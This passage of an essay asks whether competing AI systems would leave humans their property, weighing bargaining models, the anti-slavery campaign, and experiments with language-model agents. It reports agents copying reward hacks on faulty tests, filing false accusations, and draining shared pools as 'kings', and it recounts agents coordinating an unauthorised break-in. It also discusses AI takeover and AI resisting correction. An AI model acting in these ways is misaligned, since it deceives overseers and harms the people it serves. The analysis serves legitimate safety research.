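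Assadi also said that people want pigs specifically for their meat, which is unusually good to eat. Human bodies hold very little of the raw material that humans control, so an AI system that wanted raw materials would gain far more by taking people's other property. People who lost their land and homes could still starve.

Assadi's last answer was that most people have never imagined they might live under more powerful beings, whereas AI systems would know that their successors were coming. Filan pointed out that people who work on the dangers of AI are aware of this possibility, yet most of them are not vegetarian, though he was fairly sure that more of them are than usual. Assadi conceded the point and said perhaps he should go back to being vegetarian.

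One person's diet hardly creates a precedent, and people who work on AI may doubt that an AI system would care what they had eaten. Pigs also do not refute the claim about ants, because nobody can make a pig an offer. But the Cherokee and the Tasmanians could both understand an offer, and they lost their land to people who found it easier not to make one or not to honour it. Being able to negotiate is necessary for membership, but the evidence that it is sufficient is poor.

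### Would every civilisation condemn theft?

AI systems might define membership broadly because they could see that any sensible society would. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, develops this idea in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026). He begins with two people who have to meet in Paris tomorrow but cannot communicate. Both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each expects the other to expect it. If ten strangers also have to meet them, the tower becomes an even safer guess.

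Critch then imagines a similar game with beings from every kind of successful civilisation. Each must say whether stealing is good or bad, and tries only to match the answer most of the others will give. If most say "bad", he calls stealing Schelling-bad, after Thomas Schelling, who introduced the idea of a focal point.

He thinks "bad" would win. Any civilisation needs its members' plans and resources to stay fairly stable, so the case for a norm against stealing is short and easy to find. It is hard to imagine a civilisation flourishing while teaching that stealing is good, since everyone would have to devote so much to guarding their belongings. Each player can notice this difference and expect the others to notice it too. That makes "bad" the obvious guess, and it becomes safer as more players settle on it.

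Critch claims that a norm strangers can work out for themselves is useful to anyone who wants to be recognised as a reliable partner. He does not claim that all these civilisations would refrain from stealing, or even disapprove of it. They might recognise the expected answer and ignore it. He recalls that in some communities where he grew up, everyone would have known to answer that premarital sex was bad, though most people were having it.

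This view has an obvious difficulty, which Critch addresses. A society might protect only its own members. He says a civilisation that forbids theft among its own people but robs everyone else has already accepted the norm and merely applied it narrowly. The same reasoning applies to groups, since they belong to larger groups that do better when their members don't rob one another. He concludes that it would be Schelling-bad to irrevocably exclude a class such as "humans" or "AIs" from the possible partners.

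A commenter replied that such a civilisation would find the original question unnatural because it combines two different acts. In the commenter's view, members asked about each act separately would readily agree that stealing from insiders is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. Critch still thought the cosmic answer about outsiders would be "bad", since theft between groups is theft on a larger scale. But he allowed that the answer to whether it is better to steal from outsiders or insiders might well be "outsiders".

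Critch's reasoning extends to larger groups only if the outsiders have something to contribute. European states gained by not raiding one another because each had trade to lose and feared the others' armies. A larger society of AI systems and unproductive humans might do just as well, by its own measure of growth, if the AI systems took everything. In that case, the reasoning faces the difficulty Hume raised about creatures too weak to resist.

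His definition of stealing has a similar gap. It covers taking things without permission from an agent "capable of mutual coordination", in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. He deliberately leaves out stable predation and parasitism, in which everybody knows what to expect. AI systems that thought humans incapable of coordinating with them could take human property without stealing in this sense. The same might be true of systems that took a predictable share of human property every year.

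Another commenter doubted that every civilisation would ask about stealing. He said that he constantly shuts down AI agents that are writing code for him and takes back the resources he gave them. A whole civilisation might work this way internally, with countless agents serving one central system, and might regard asking permission as a waste of time. Critch questioned whether it makes sense to treat such agents as separate from the larger system that uses them. Even on the commenter's view, five such systems with different goals would need a rule against robbing one another, though they would have no experience of applying it to anyone else.

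The five systems could also talk to each other, unlike two people separated in Paris, who need an obvious meeting place because they can't telephone. The systems could negotiate at length and write a rule as detailed as they liked, including a list of whose property it protected. Critch's argument applies better to strangers the systems have yet to meet, such as their own successors or a civilisation from another star. A system that hoped to deal with those strangers might not want to be known for having robbed its makers.

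The norm against irrevocable exclusion would still leave AI systems a good deal of room to exclude humans. Critch also expects civilisations to approve of caution in choosing partners, and of rewarding those who can show they are trustworthy. AI systems could respect both norms by telling humans that they might join as soon as they could prove their good faith in the way AI systems do. European governments told colonised peoples much the same thing, and kept the right to decide when anyone had met the conditions.

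## Whether AI systems that care about humans could protect them

Britain spent heavily from 1807 to 1867 to suppress the Atlantic slave trade, protecting Africans even as European governments were deciding that they did not count as civilised. It did not need these Africans as allies or fear that anyone would enslave the British next, and its own merchants had been making a great deal of money from the trade. This campaign is therefore the best place to look for evidence that care can sustain a norm that self-interest would not.

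### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. Just before it began, British ships carried about half of the slaves taken across the Atlantic, and British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign killed about 5,000 Britons, mostly through disease, and cost an average of 1.78 per cent of national income a year for sixty years. By comparison, rich countries gave 0.23 per cent of their income in aid without commercial conditions between 1975 and 1996.

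The navy, courts and diplomacy took only 0.05 per cent of income. Most of the rest of the cost was business that Britain gave up, such as selling slaves and supplying its sugar colonies. Similarly, an AI system that cared about humans might give up far more by leaving human land unused than it would spend on stopping weaker systems from taking it.

Britain could police the slave trade easily because it dominated the sea. It had destroyed French and Spanish naval power at Trafalgar in 1805, and no other country could have kept squadrons off Africa, South America and the Caribbean for decades. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), the patrols used over 14 per cent of the Royal Navy's fleet at their peak, captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people.

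Yet the patrols reduced the trade only modestly. International law protected merchant ships from foreign searches, so slavers sailed under the flags of countries that had not agreed to be searched. Britain could override this rule only when the other country was weak. It began searching Portuguese ships without Portugal's permission in 1839, and in 1850 it sent warships into Brazilian harbours to burn slave ships. Brazil then enforced its own ban on importing slaves, which reduced the trade far more than the patrols had. But when Britain claimed in 1841 that it had a right to check ships flying the American flag, the United States objected fiercely and Britain backed down. France withdrew from a mutual search agreement in 1845.

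In a multipolar world, an AI system that cared about humans would face rivals about as strong as itself. It could coerce weaker systems, as Britain coerced Brazil, but it would have to persuade the strong ones. Persuasion can work, though slowly. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes how decades of negotiation produced one of the first international treaty regimes and, from the mid-1840s, a growing consensus that slavery was a crime against humanity. Britain's campaign went against the prevailing rules when it began, and it helped to change them.

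Kaufmann and Pape trace Britain's persistence to domestic politics. Protestant Dissenters, who belonged to churches outside the Church of England, formed the core of the antislavery movement. Many believed that God would punish England for slavery, and they saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established Church as parts of one corrupt system. Ending the slave trade was part of reforming their own country, which helps explain why they would sacrifice so much for it.

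The Dissenters were never a majority, but either main party could lose power by offending them. They made up about 21 per cent of voters after the electoral reform of 1832, and the gap between the two parties was 4 to 16 per cent of the vote in the elections from 1835 to 1857. In 1841 the government proposed to end the tariffs that kept out sugar grown by slaves, and it fell after 33 of its own MPs deserted it. Kaufmann and Pape call this kind of alliance between politicians and moral activists a "saintly logroll".

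A caring AI system might gain influence in the same way. Suppose two of the five systems oppose another two, and the fifth cares about humans. Each side needs the fifth's support, so the fifth could demand protection for human property in return. It would lose this influence if the other four settled their quarrel, or if they stood to lose more by protecting humans than they would gain from its support. The British coalition's influence was similarly limited. Parliament did equalise the sugar duties in 1846, which increased demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba while the navy was still hunting slave ships.

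### How much care would be enough

The earlier discussion of leverage applied Mohseni's model to AI systems that don't care about humans at all. The model also shows how much a fully independent AI system would need to care about humans to protect them. The system gives weight α (alpha) to human welfare and 1 − α to its own goal, where α lies between 0 and 1. Its capability κ (kappa) is how much of its goal it could achieve with all the world's resources. Human welfare before AI is b, which is about 0.63 in the model, and humans need a share x of the world's resources to reach that level.

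Leaving humans the share x reduces the system's own output by κx and gives humans b. It prefers this to leaving them nothing only if αb is at least (1 − α)κx, which means that

α ≥ κx/(κx + b).

If humans need a tenth of resources and κ is 10, the system gives up 1 unit of output and α must be at least 0.61. If κ is 100, it gives up 10 units for the same human welfare, and α must be at least 0.94.

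This is a lower bound, because a system that would rather leave humans a tenth than nothing might still prefer to leave them less than a tenth. Mohseni also derives the exact requirement for a system with nearly all the bargaining power. The table gives both figures for humans who need a tenth.

| AI capability (κ) | Lower bound on care (α) | Care needed if the AI sets the terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
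| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

A system that falls just short can leave humans much worse off. With κ at 100, a system with α of 0.95 would leave them about 6 per cent of resources, which gives them three-quarters of their old welfare. With α below about 0.91, it would take everything it could. The exact values depend on the units for human welfare and AI output, so 0.94 does not mean that 94 per cent of a system's motives must be good. Mohseni relies only on the rise towards 1, which happens whatever the units.

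That rise occurs only if the system's goals are insatiable, meaning that the more capable it becomes, the more it gains from each extra unit of resources relative to what humans gain. A system that wanted to solve a fixed list of scientific problems might have no use for more land once it could solve them all. If greater capability did not make resources more valuable to the system, the first row of the table would apply however capable it became. In Mohseni's 16,384 combinations of settings, 42 per cent required care of at least 0.9 when the value of the goal grew with capability, and none did when it didn't. The requirement would also level off, at about 0.73, if the productivity of resources held by humans grew as fast as the AI system's capability.

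A system with limited goals might still want to rule humans. Mohseni considers humans who value being able to correct the system as well as having enough to live on. Correction threatens even modest goals. Suppose that leaving humans in control creates an even chance that they will undo a goal worth 0.8 to the system, and that control contributes 0.4 to human welfare. The system then expects to lose 0.4 and humans gain 0.4, so it will accept human control only if α, the weight it puts on human welfare (with 1 − α on its own goal), is at least 0.5. If humans became better at correcting the system, raising the chance to 90 per cent, α would have to be at least 0.64. The better humans are at correcting the system, the more it must care about them to leave them in control.

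An AI system's care protects people less if it is aimed at an imperfect measure of their welfare. For example, training might produce a system that cares about how satisfied people say they are, which only partly reflects how well they live. In the model, if real welfare makes up half of what the system cares about and the other half is fixed, an α of 0.97 has the same effect as an α of 0.94 aimed at welfare itself. At κ = 100, this reduces the system's care from just enough to too little.

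### One caring system or many

In a world with many powerful AI systems, humans might not need every system to care about them, because those that did could protect humans from the rest. In a draft paper on whether to expect one superintelligent system or several, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new system has a one-in-ten chance of sharing human values. If a single system defeated all the others, there would be only a one-in-ten chance that it shared those values. If a large population of systems survived, about a tenth of them would side with humans. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans could survive if a critical mass of systems were aligned with them, even if most were not.

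The argument came up again when Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, objected that a paper on how humanity might survive AI had neglected futures with many superhuman systems. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), who wrote that paper, replied in *AI Survival Stories: Responses to Critics* with a simple model in which the systems bargain instead of fighting, and the aligned ones get resources in proportion to their numbers. If a tenth of the systems were aligned, humanity would survive with roughly a tenth of all resources, which anyone who dislikes risk should prefer to a one-in-ten chance of getting them all.

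Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons why AI systems that care about humans might fail to protect them. AI systems might fight each other, misaligned systems might find it easy to destroy humanity despite the others, and caring systems might be less capable and so bargain badly. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that humans could die as bystanders in a long war between AI systems, even if many of the systems were on the humans' side.

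The calculation also depends on a large population. If each of the five systems in the opening case independently had a one-in-ten chance of caring about humans, there would be a 59 per cent chance that none did. With fifty systems, the chance would be about half of 1 per cent. But if several systems came from the same developer or the same training method, a mistake could affect all of them, and having more systems would give less reassurance.

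Mohseni takes Cappelen and colleagues to suggest that a single well-aligned system would be enough, although their model relies on a share of the population. He argues that one would not be enough, because helping humans is a public good among the systems that care about them. When one system gives resources to humans, all the others that care get what they wanted without giving anything, so each prefers that another give instead. Mohseni finds that a system gives only if every system that cares more has already given everything it has.

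Suppose the five systems each control 20 of 100 units, with κ at 100. One has an α of 0.98 and the other four have 0.95. The first would like humans to have about 16 units, and the others would like them to have about 6. The first system gives all 16, and the others give nothing because humans already have more than 6. Humans do well at first. But the generous system keeps only 4 units while the others keep 20 each, so it falls behind if systems grow by investing what they keep. Mohseni proves that under such growth the human share eventually drops to a tenth or less if even one system with resources cares too little about humans, which in this example means an α of about 0.96 or lower.

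Other governments similarly left Britain to suppress the slave trade. The United States banned slave imports in 1808 but did almost nothing to stop slavers using its flag until 1862. Britain kept up its efforts anyway. Kaufmann and Pape suggest that governments acting jointly may each ask whether they are paying more than their share, whereas for Britain, acting alone against opposition, persistence became a matter of national pride. The British colonies' share of world sugar production fell to 15 per cent by 1850. Britain could afford this because West Indian sugar had been worth only about 4 per cent of its national income. An AI system that fell so far behind in one business might lose its place among the great powers.

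Mohseni reaches a different result from Cappelen and colleagues partly because their caring systems do different things. Mohseni's give away their own resources, while Cappelen and colleagues' bargain with the other systems over everything. A caring system that made chips could also refuse to supply any system that robbed humans or traded with the robber. The others would then have a selfish reason to respect human property, and the chipmaker would not have to support humans by itself. Axelrod's metanorm could not get started when too few players were willing to punish, but a system that cared about humans might be willing to go first. Even one such chipmaker could then help protect humans a good deal, if the other systems could not easily replace its chips.

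### Whether slight kindness would spare humans

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks far weaker care might be enough to keep humans alive. In an online exchange with Nate Soares, he measured an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would use to help weak agents get what they want. He thought humans would collectively devote much more than a millionth, and found it strange to be confident that AI systems would devote less than a trillionth. Such shares could matter because an AI economy might spread far beyond Earth. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a system using nearly all the rest could leave Earth its sunlight by giving up well under a millionth of its resources.

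Christiano's main evidence is that humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, care a little about creatures that cannot threaten them. Humans evolved without anyone trying to make them kind, whereas AI developers reward systems for treating people well and train them on human writing, so he saw no good reason to think kindness would be much rarer in AI. He also argued that a mind with many messy motives has many chances to include a kind one, and that training would hardly select against a motive too weak to affect performance.

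Soares had argued in *Niceness is unnatural* that human kindness depends on many details of how humans work, and that those details would probably be different in a very different mind. In the exchange, he accepted that an AI system spending a trillionth of its resources on satisfying human preferences in precisely the right way might well give people an enjoyable future. But he thought there were many other ways to satisfy preferences. A system might grant wishes literally, so that only the most careful people would avoid ruining themselves. It might also use the same resources for something it liked better. Soares said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that eventually taught the fish the meaning of friendship, which the fish might not have chosen.

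Christiano replied that ordinary people who want to help someone ask what the person wants, and try something else if the person hates the idea. A helper does not need a complete theory of human values to notice that people object to being killed. Soares answered that people's preferences are not very consistent, so they might agree to every step of a change and still end up with a result they would have rejected at the start. The discussion moved Soares somewhat towards thinking that an AI system would keep humans and alter them to suit itself, rather than kill them.

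The British abolitionists offer some support to both. They could see that enslaved people wanted to be free, and could act on that without understanding African cultures. Kaufmann and Pape point out that the abolitionists also had little respect for those cultures, and wanted to turn freed slaves into pious Christians and docile workers. Parliament at first made the freed slaves serve an "apprenticeship" under their former owners because it feared they were unprepared for freedom. It also voted £20 million in compensation, all of it for the owners. Abolitionists opposed the payment, and forced an early end to apprenticeship in 1838 after the owners continued to mistreat the workers.

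Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. He thought AI systems that cared a little about humans might still fail to coordinate to spare them, kill many in a war for control, or find that leaving humans alone set back their other goals too much. Another participant estimated that sparing Earth might delay an AI system's expansion into space by about a month, which Christiano thought was roughly right. A system that discounted the future by 1 per cent a year would lose nearly a thousandth of the value of its plans through that delay. To accept that loss, it would need to be hundreds of times kinder than a system willing to give up only a millionth.

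Slight kindness would be even less likely to make one system protect humans from another. Britain spent 0.05 per cent of its income, or 500 millionths, on suppressing other countries' slave trading, and it mostly succeeded against countries much weaker than itself. A system willing to spend only one millionth would leave human land alone when it had little use for it, but would not give up an important trading partner to defend that land. Four slightly kind systems might therefore take nothing from humans and still let the fifth take everything, unless they had some other reason to object.

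## What experiments with AI agents show about norms

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents object when one of them breaks a rule. An AI agent is a program that acts on its own towards a goal, usually by running a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Today's agents are far weaker than the five systems in the opening case, but they already work in groups, read one another's output and compete.

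### Conventions that nobody designed

Groups of agents can settle on a common rule without anyone proposing it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a game with 24 agents, all copies of the same language model in each run. The agents were paired at random, and each picked one of ten letters. Both agents in a pair gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent remembered only its last five games, and nobody told it that it belonged to a larger group. Even so, every group came to use a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models tested. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly.

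Some letters won much more often than others, even with models that showed no preference when researchers tested a single agent with no memory. The preference arose as the agents reacted to one another's choices. Studying one AI system by itself may therefore reveal little about the rules a society of them would adopt.

The researchers then added agents that always used a rival letter, to see how many it would take to overturn a settled convention. It took between 2 and 67 per cent of the group, depending on the model and on which letter was in place. With one model, a group that started on the weaker of two letters abandoned it even without any added agents. A convention of leaving human property alone could also be sturdy or fragile, and an observer might not be able to tell which until somebody challenged it.

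The comparison is limited because no agent could gain by departing from the agreed letter. Such a convention is like driving on the right, which suits everyone once everyone does it. A norm against robbing humans has to survive even though a violator would profit.

### How cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a rule that agents were tempted to break. He gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test no correct program could pass. Their instructions told them not to get round the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent could cheat by writing code that simply returned the wrong answer the test expected. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and fixed the design and predictions of each in advance. About four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model.

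Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code and see whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents who saw that a teammate had cheated and passed the check, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Cheating could also start without an example, since a third of the agents in the first round cheated while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that the check would accept any code that passed the visible tests.

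Condemning a cheat afterwards had only a limited effect on whether other agents cheated. When Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats in the record, 59 cheated anyway.

O'Mahoney argued that states help preserve a rule when they openly refuse to accept a violation. Vaid's results partly support this, since agents copied rejected cheats less often than accepted ones. But the record may also have taught agents how to cheat, and rejecting a cheat does not remove that knowledge. This would matter little if an AI system drove farmers off their land, because doing so requires no new insight. But if a system found a clever way to dilute shares owned by humans, other systems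 could learn the method even while condemning its use.

Objections worked much better when they came early. In one experiment, an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat that named the faulty test and the rule. Afterwards, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record had not already labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 82 per cent if it had. A second objection also helped. With one cheater on the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated after no warning, 12 after one and 2 after two. If AI systems behaved similarly, the best time to defend human property would be before anyone had accepted the first seizure.

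Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the code of six neighbours. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. Among the rest, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one. The overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds when the honest agents kept quiet, but reached only 12 per cent when they posted warnings.

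Cheating did not always persist. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on their next problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had not. But the difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Cheating on a programming test also has no obvious victim, so agents might have been slower to copy a theft.

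One model, Claude Opus 5.5 from the AI company Anthropic, resisted completely, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that in another 2026 study an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats much more often than an OpenAI model did, so a model's maker is a poor guide to its behavior. Still, the result suggests that the five systems need not all react the same way to a first violation.

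Agents have also broken rules together outside such experiments. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, about 1,200 agents meant to be working separately used the board. At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, but the attack went ahead.

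### Using enforcement as a weapon

An agent that objects needs some way to make others stop, such as reporting them to an authority that can exclude them. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested this in three simulated markets, where agents promoted products on social media, competed for chatbot users or fished in a shared lake. Each market had rules, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and any agent could report another for breaking them. The researchers made half of the agents misaligned, either by training them on unrelated bad material, such as harmful medical advice and insecure code, or by telling them to win at all costs.

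At first, a single report removed an agent from the market, and that agent earned no further rewards. As expected, the misaligned agents broke the rules more often than the others, but they also filed false reports to remove competitors. Even those trained only on the unrelated material did this. In the social media and chatbot markets, honest agents were removed nearly as fast as misaligned ones.

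In the fishing scenario, by contrast, agents trained on bad material mostly reported real violations, probably because they were victims themselves, since overfishing left less for them to catch. If one AI system robbed humans, the other four would not be victims, so they would be more like the advertisers, who gained by removing a rival whether or not it had done anything wrong.

Ye and Steinhardt then tried better ways to handle reports. One was to have a small language model check each accusation before removing anyone. Another was to remove any agent whose accusation failed the check, which deterred liars but also punished honest mistakes. They also gave each agent a reliability score that depended on its past reports:

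(2 + true reports) / (3 + true reports + false reports).

Every agent starts with a score of 2/3, or about 0.67. The platform checks an accused agent only when its accusers' scores add up to at least that much, so an agent known for lying cannot trigger a check alone. But it can protect its score by mixing lies with true reports, and after ten of each its score is still 0.52.

To prevent this, the researchers made each false report count more than the last. If the first counts as three false reports, the second as six and the third as nine, the same agent's score falls to 0.07. An honest agent's score drops to 0.33 after one mistake, but two true reports bring it back to 0.5.

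The table gives results for the chatbot market. A score of 1 means the method distinguished violators from honest agents no better than random removal would, and higher scores are better.

| How the platform handles reports | Agents trained on bad material | Agents told to abuse reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Removes anyone reported | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| Checks each report first | 1.89 | 1.36 |
| Checks, and removes accusers who are wrong | 0.72 | 6.83 |
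| Uses reliability scores | 1.41 | 1.62 |
| Uses reliability scores with escalating penalties | 2.39 | 1.83 |

Removing mistaken accusers worked extremely well against agents that lied constantly, but it did worse than chance against the subtler agents because it kept removing honest agents that had made a mistake. Escalating penalties were seldom the best option, but they came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of market and misaligned agent. They would therefore be the safest choice for a society that didn't know what kind of violators it had.

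This is good news for enforcement among AI systems, but all three markets relied on a platform with authority over the agents to judge the evidence and carry out the removals. The five systems would have no such platform unless they built one and agreed to obey it. They would also have to decide whether to accept reports from humans. A system that wanted human land might accuse the owners of breaking the rules, and humans might be too slow to answer a large number of false accusations.

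### How stronger agents treat weaker ones

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one agent power over others that could not punish it or talk to one another. Four copies of the same model shared a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. After each round, the money left in the pool doubled, up to the original $120, but if less than $12 was left, the pool was gone for good. In the equal version, each agent could take up to $30 per round. In another version, one agent, the king, moved last and could take everything the others had left.

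An agent earned one point for every $3 it took and another for every $4 left in the pool at the end of the round. Taking $3 therefore earned it a net quarter of a point and lost every other agent three-quarters of a point. But over the whole game, an agent would earn less by taking everything than if nobody took anything. A king who took all $120 at once would earn 40 points and nothing afterwards, whereas if the pool were left alone, each agent would earn 30 points a round, or 360 in all.

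Many kings were greedy anyway. Across eleven models, the share of games in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds fell by 73 per cent when there was a king, and by 87 per cent when the king could also lie about how much was in the pool. All five of GPT-5's games among equals lasted to the end, but none of its games with a king did. GPT-4o-mini kings took 96 per cent of what the others left, and the pool collapsed almost at once. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because the same model answered every question correctly when Borah tested it on how much an agent could take without running the pool down.

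Thompson's patient ruler, who takes little enough that his subjects can keep producing, would have done much better than most of these kings. GPT-4o came closest. Its pool survived in all five games with a king, who took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last, when the pool no longer had to be preserved for later rounds. Such restraint would give humans little protection if an AI system could foresee a time when it no longer needed them. Borah's game also had only one king, so it doesn't show how several kings would restrain one another.

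Agents can be generous in simpler situations. Economists use the dictator game to measure how people treat someone who cannot retaliate. One player divides a sum of money, and the other has to accept the result. In *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), language models tended towards an even split and gave away more than people usually do. Some often gave away most of the money, though the Chinese model Qwen was more selfish, and longer background instructions could change the results a good deal. Models have probably read many descriptions of this game, and the fair answer is not hard to see. The shared pool may have been a better test, because its kings had to work out for themselves what restraint required.

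Most dealings between AI systems and humans would probably look more like ordinary bargaining. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. The agents made 186 real deals without asking permission. In parallel trials, the company secretly gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. A broken bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one.

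The people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals at 4.06, compared with 4.05 for people with the stronger model. Of 28 people who had the stronger model in one trial and the weaker one in another, 11 preferred the weaker one's results. If humans relied on weaker agents to deal with stronger ones, they could become steadily poorer through sales they had agreed to, and other systems would have no reason to step in because nobody would have broken a norm.

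Two other studies found that more capable models bargain better. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger models negotiated better. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the more capable of two models from the same family took a larger share whether it was buying or selling, mainly because it held out longer. The pattern was less reliable between models from different companies, where general ability alone did not predict which model would do better.

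But using leverage is a different skill from haggling, and present models seem poor at it. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied the quality of each side's alternatives to a deal and the time pressure it faced. Most models responded little to these differences, and they conceded more from the stronger position than from the weaker one, the reverse of what bargaining theory recommends. Humans who deal with such models may do better than Mohseni's calculations suggest, but only until developers train the models to use their advantages.

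### A shared taste for AI writing

It is harder to test whether AI systems would distinguish between themselves and humans, but one set of experiments is relevant. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to choose between two texts about the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a language model, without telling them which was which. For products, the models chose GPT-4's text 89 per cent of the time, while human raters, who also weren't told who wrote each text, chose it only 36 per cent of the time. The gap was smaller for research papers (78 per cent against 61) and films (70 against 58). The human figures are rough because only 13 people took part.

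The models shared this preference for AI writing, even when it came from a rival company's model. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed nearly 22,000 of the choices and found little sign that models preferred their own writing in particular. They chose their own text only about 2 percentage points more often than one would expect from how popular each text was and how much each model favoured AI writing in general, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

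If AI systems from competing companies had each favoured only their own kind, humans might have hoped to play them off against one another. A taste they all share is more worrying because it separates AI from humans, which is where Assadi doubted a line would form. But the models were choosing between advertisements, and a buyer who prefers one seller's style does not usually think the other has no rights. People can also get around this preference by having an AI system write their text. Laurito and colleagues warn that this could become a "gate tax", since people would have to pay for a good model or lose business to those who did.

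### Agents with nothing to lose

These experiments leave out several things that might restrain the five systems. An agent in a simulated market owns nothing, so the experiments cannot test Assadi's argument that AI systems would spare humans for fear of being next.

Reputation hardly matters to these agents either. Vaid's agents usually handled one or two problems, and Ye and Steinhardt's markets closed after 15 rounds. After a trial ends, nobody refuses to deal with an agent because of how it behaved. In repeated-game terms, δ (the weight given to future interactions) is close to zero at the end of the experiment, so some of the cheating might disappear among systems that expected to meet again for decades. Most of the experimental groups were also copies of one or two models, which may imitate one another more readily than systems with different designs and goals.

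Training by humans could bias the results in the other direction. Companies train their models to be helpful, follow instructions and seem fair, which may explain the even splits in the dictator game and Claude's refusal to cheat. If AI systems took over training their successors, they might keep these habits or drop them. The misaligned agents are no better as a forecast, because Ye and Steinhardt made them misaligned on purpose and chose how many to include.

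None of these experiments tests whether an agent would give something up to protect a party that can never help it in return, which is the choice the other four systems would face. Borah describes a 2025 experiment that came somewhat closer, in which agents could pay to punish others for not contributing to a common fund. Models designed to reason at length before acting tended not to pay and left the punishing to others, even though they too would have gained from a larger fund.

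## What would make protective norms break down

The agents in these experiments interacted for a few rounds at most. A norm protecting humans would have to last for decades while the AI systems following it grew, merged or replaced one another. Several of these changes could end the norm even if every system had respected it until then.

### A system that pulls far ahead

If one of the five systems became strong enough to defeat the other four together, nobody could punish it for robbing humans. In the formula for restraint, c (what a violator loses in every later round) would fall to zero, so any gain would be reason enough for a seizure. The system would also have no stronger party to fear, so humans would be safe only if it cared about them.

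Assadi concedes that his argument does not cover a system that could kill everyone by itself and build whatever it wanted within days. The argument relies on AI systems needing one another's confidence, and such a system would not need it. Most writers who expected one system to gain such a lead thought it would come from a feedback loop, in which AI systems improve their own software and the improved systems do the next round of research faster. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion if it happens quickly enough without new chips.

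Assadi assesses the chance of an explosion with a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth. The model depends on r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total research effort behind it doubles. If AI systems do all the research, doubling the software's efficiency amounts to doubling the number of researchers. If r is 2, doubling the total effort produces four times as many researchers. The next doubling of effort takes twice as much work, so they finish it in half the time, and progress keeps speeding up. If r is 0.5, there are only 41 per cent more researchers, so the next doubling takes 41 per cent longer and progress slows down. An explosion requires r to be above 1.

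Assadi thought r in recent AI research was about as likely as not to be above 1, though he called the estimates extremely noisy. The one he considered most reliable, from work on computer chess, was also the lowest. Past progress also relied on more chips and new data. During a software explosion there would be no time to build many chips, and AI systems would have to produce all their own data. He points out that they could discover new facts about chess without access to the outside world, but not about geography. He therefore put the chance of an explosion at only 5 to 10 per cent.

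He last edited the essay containing this estimate in January 2026. In November, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative.

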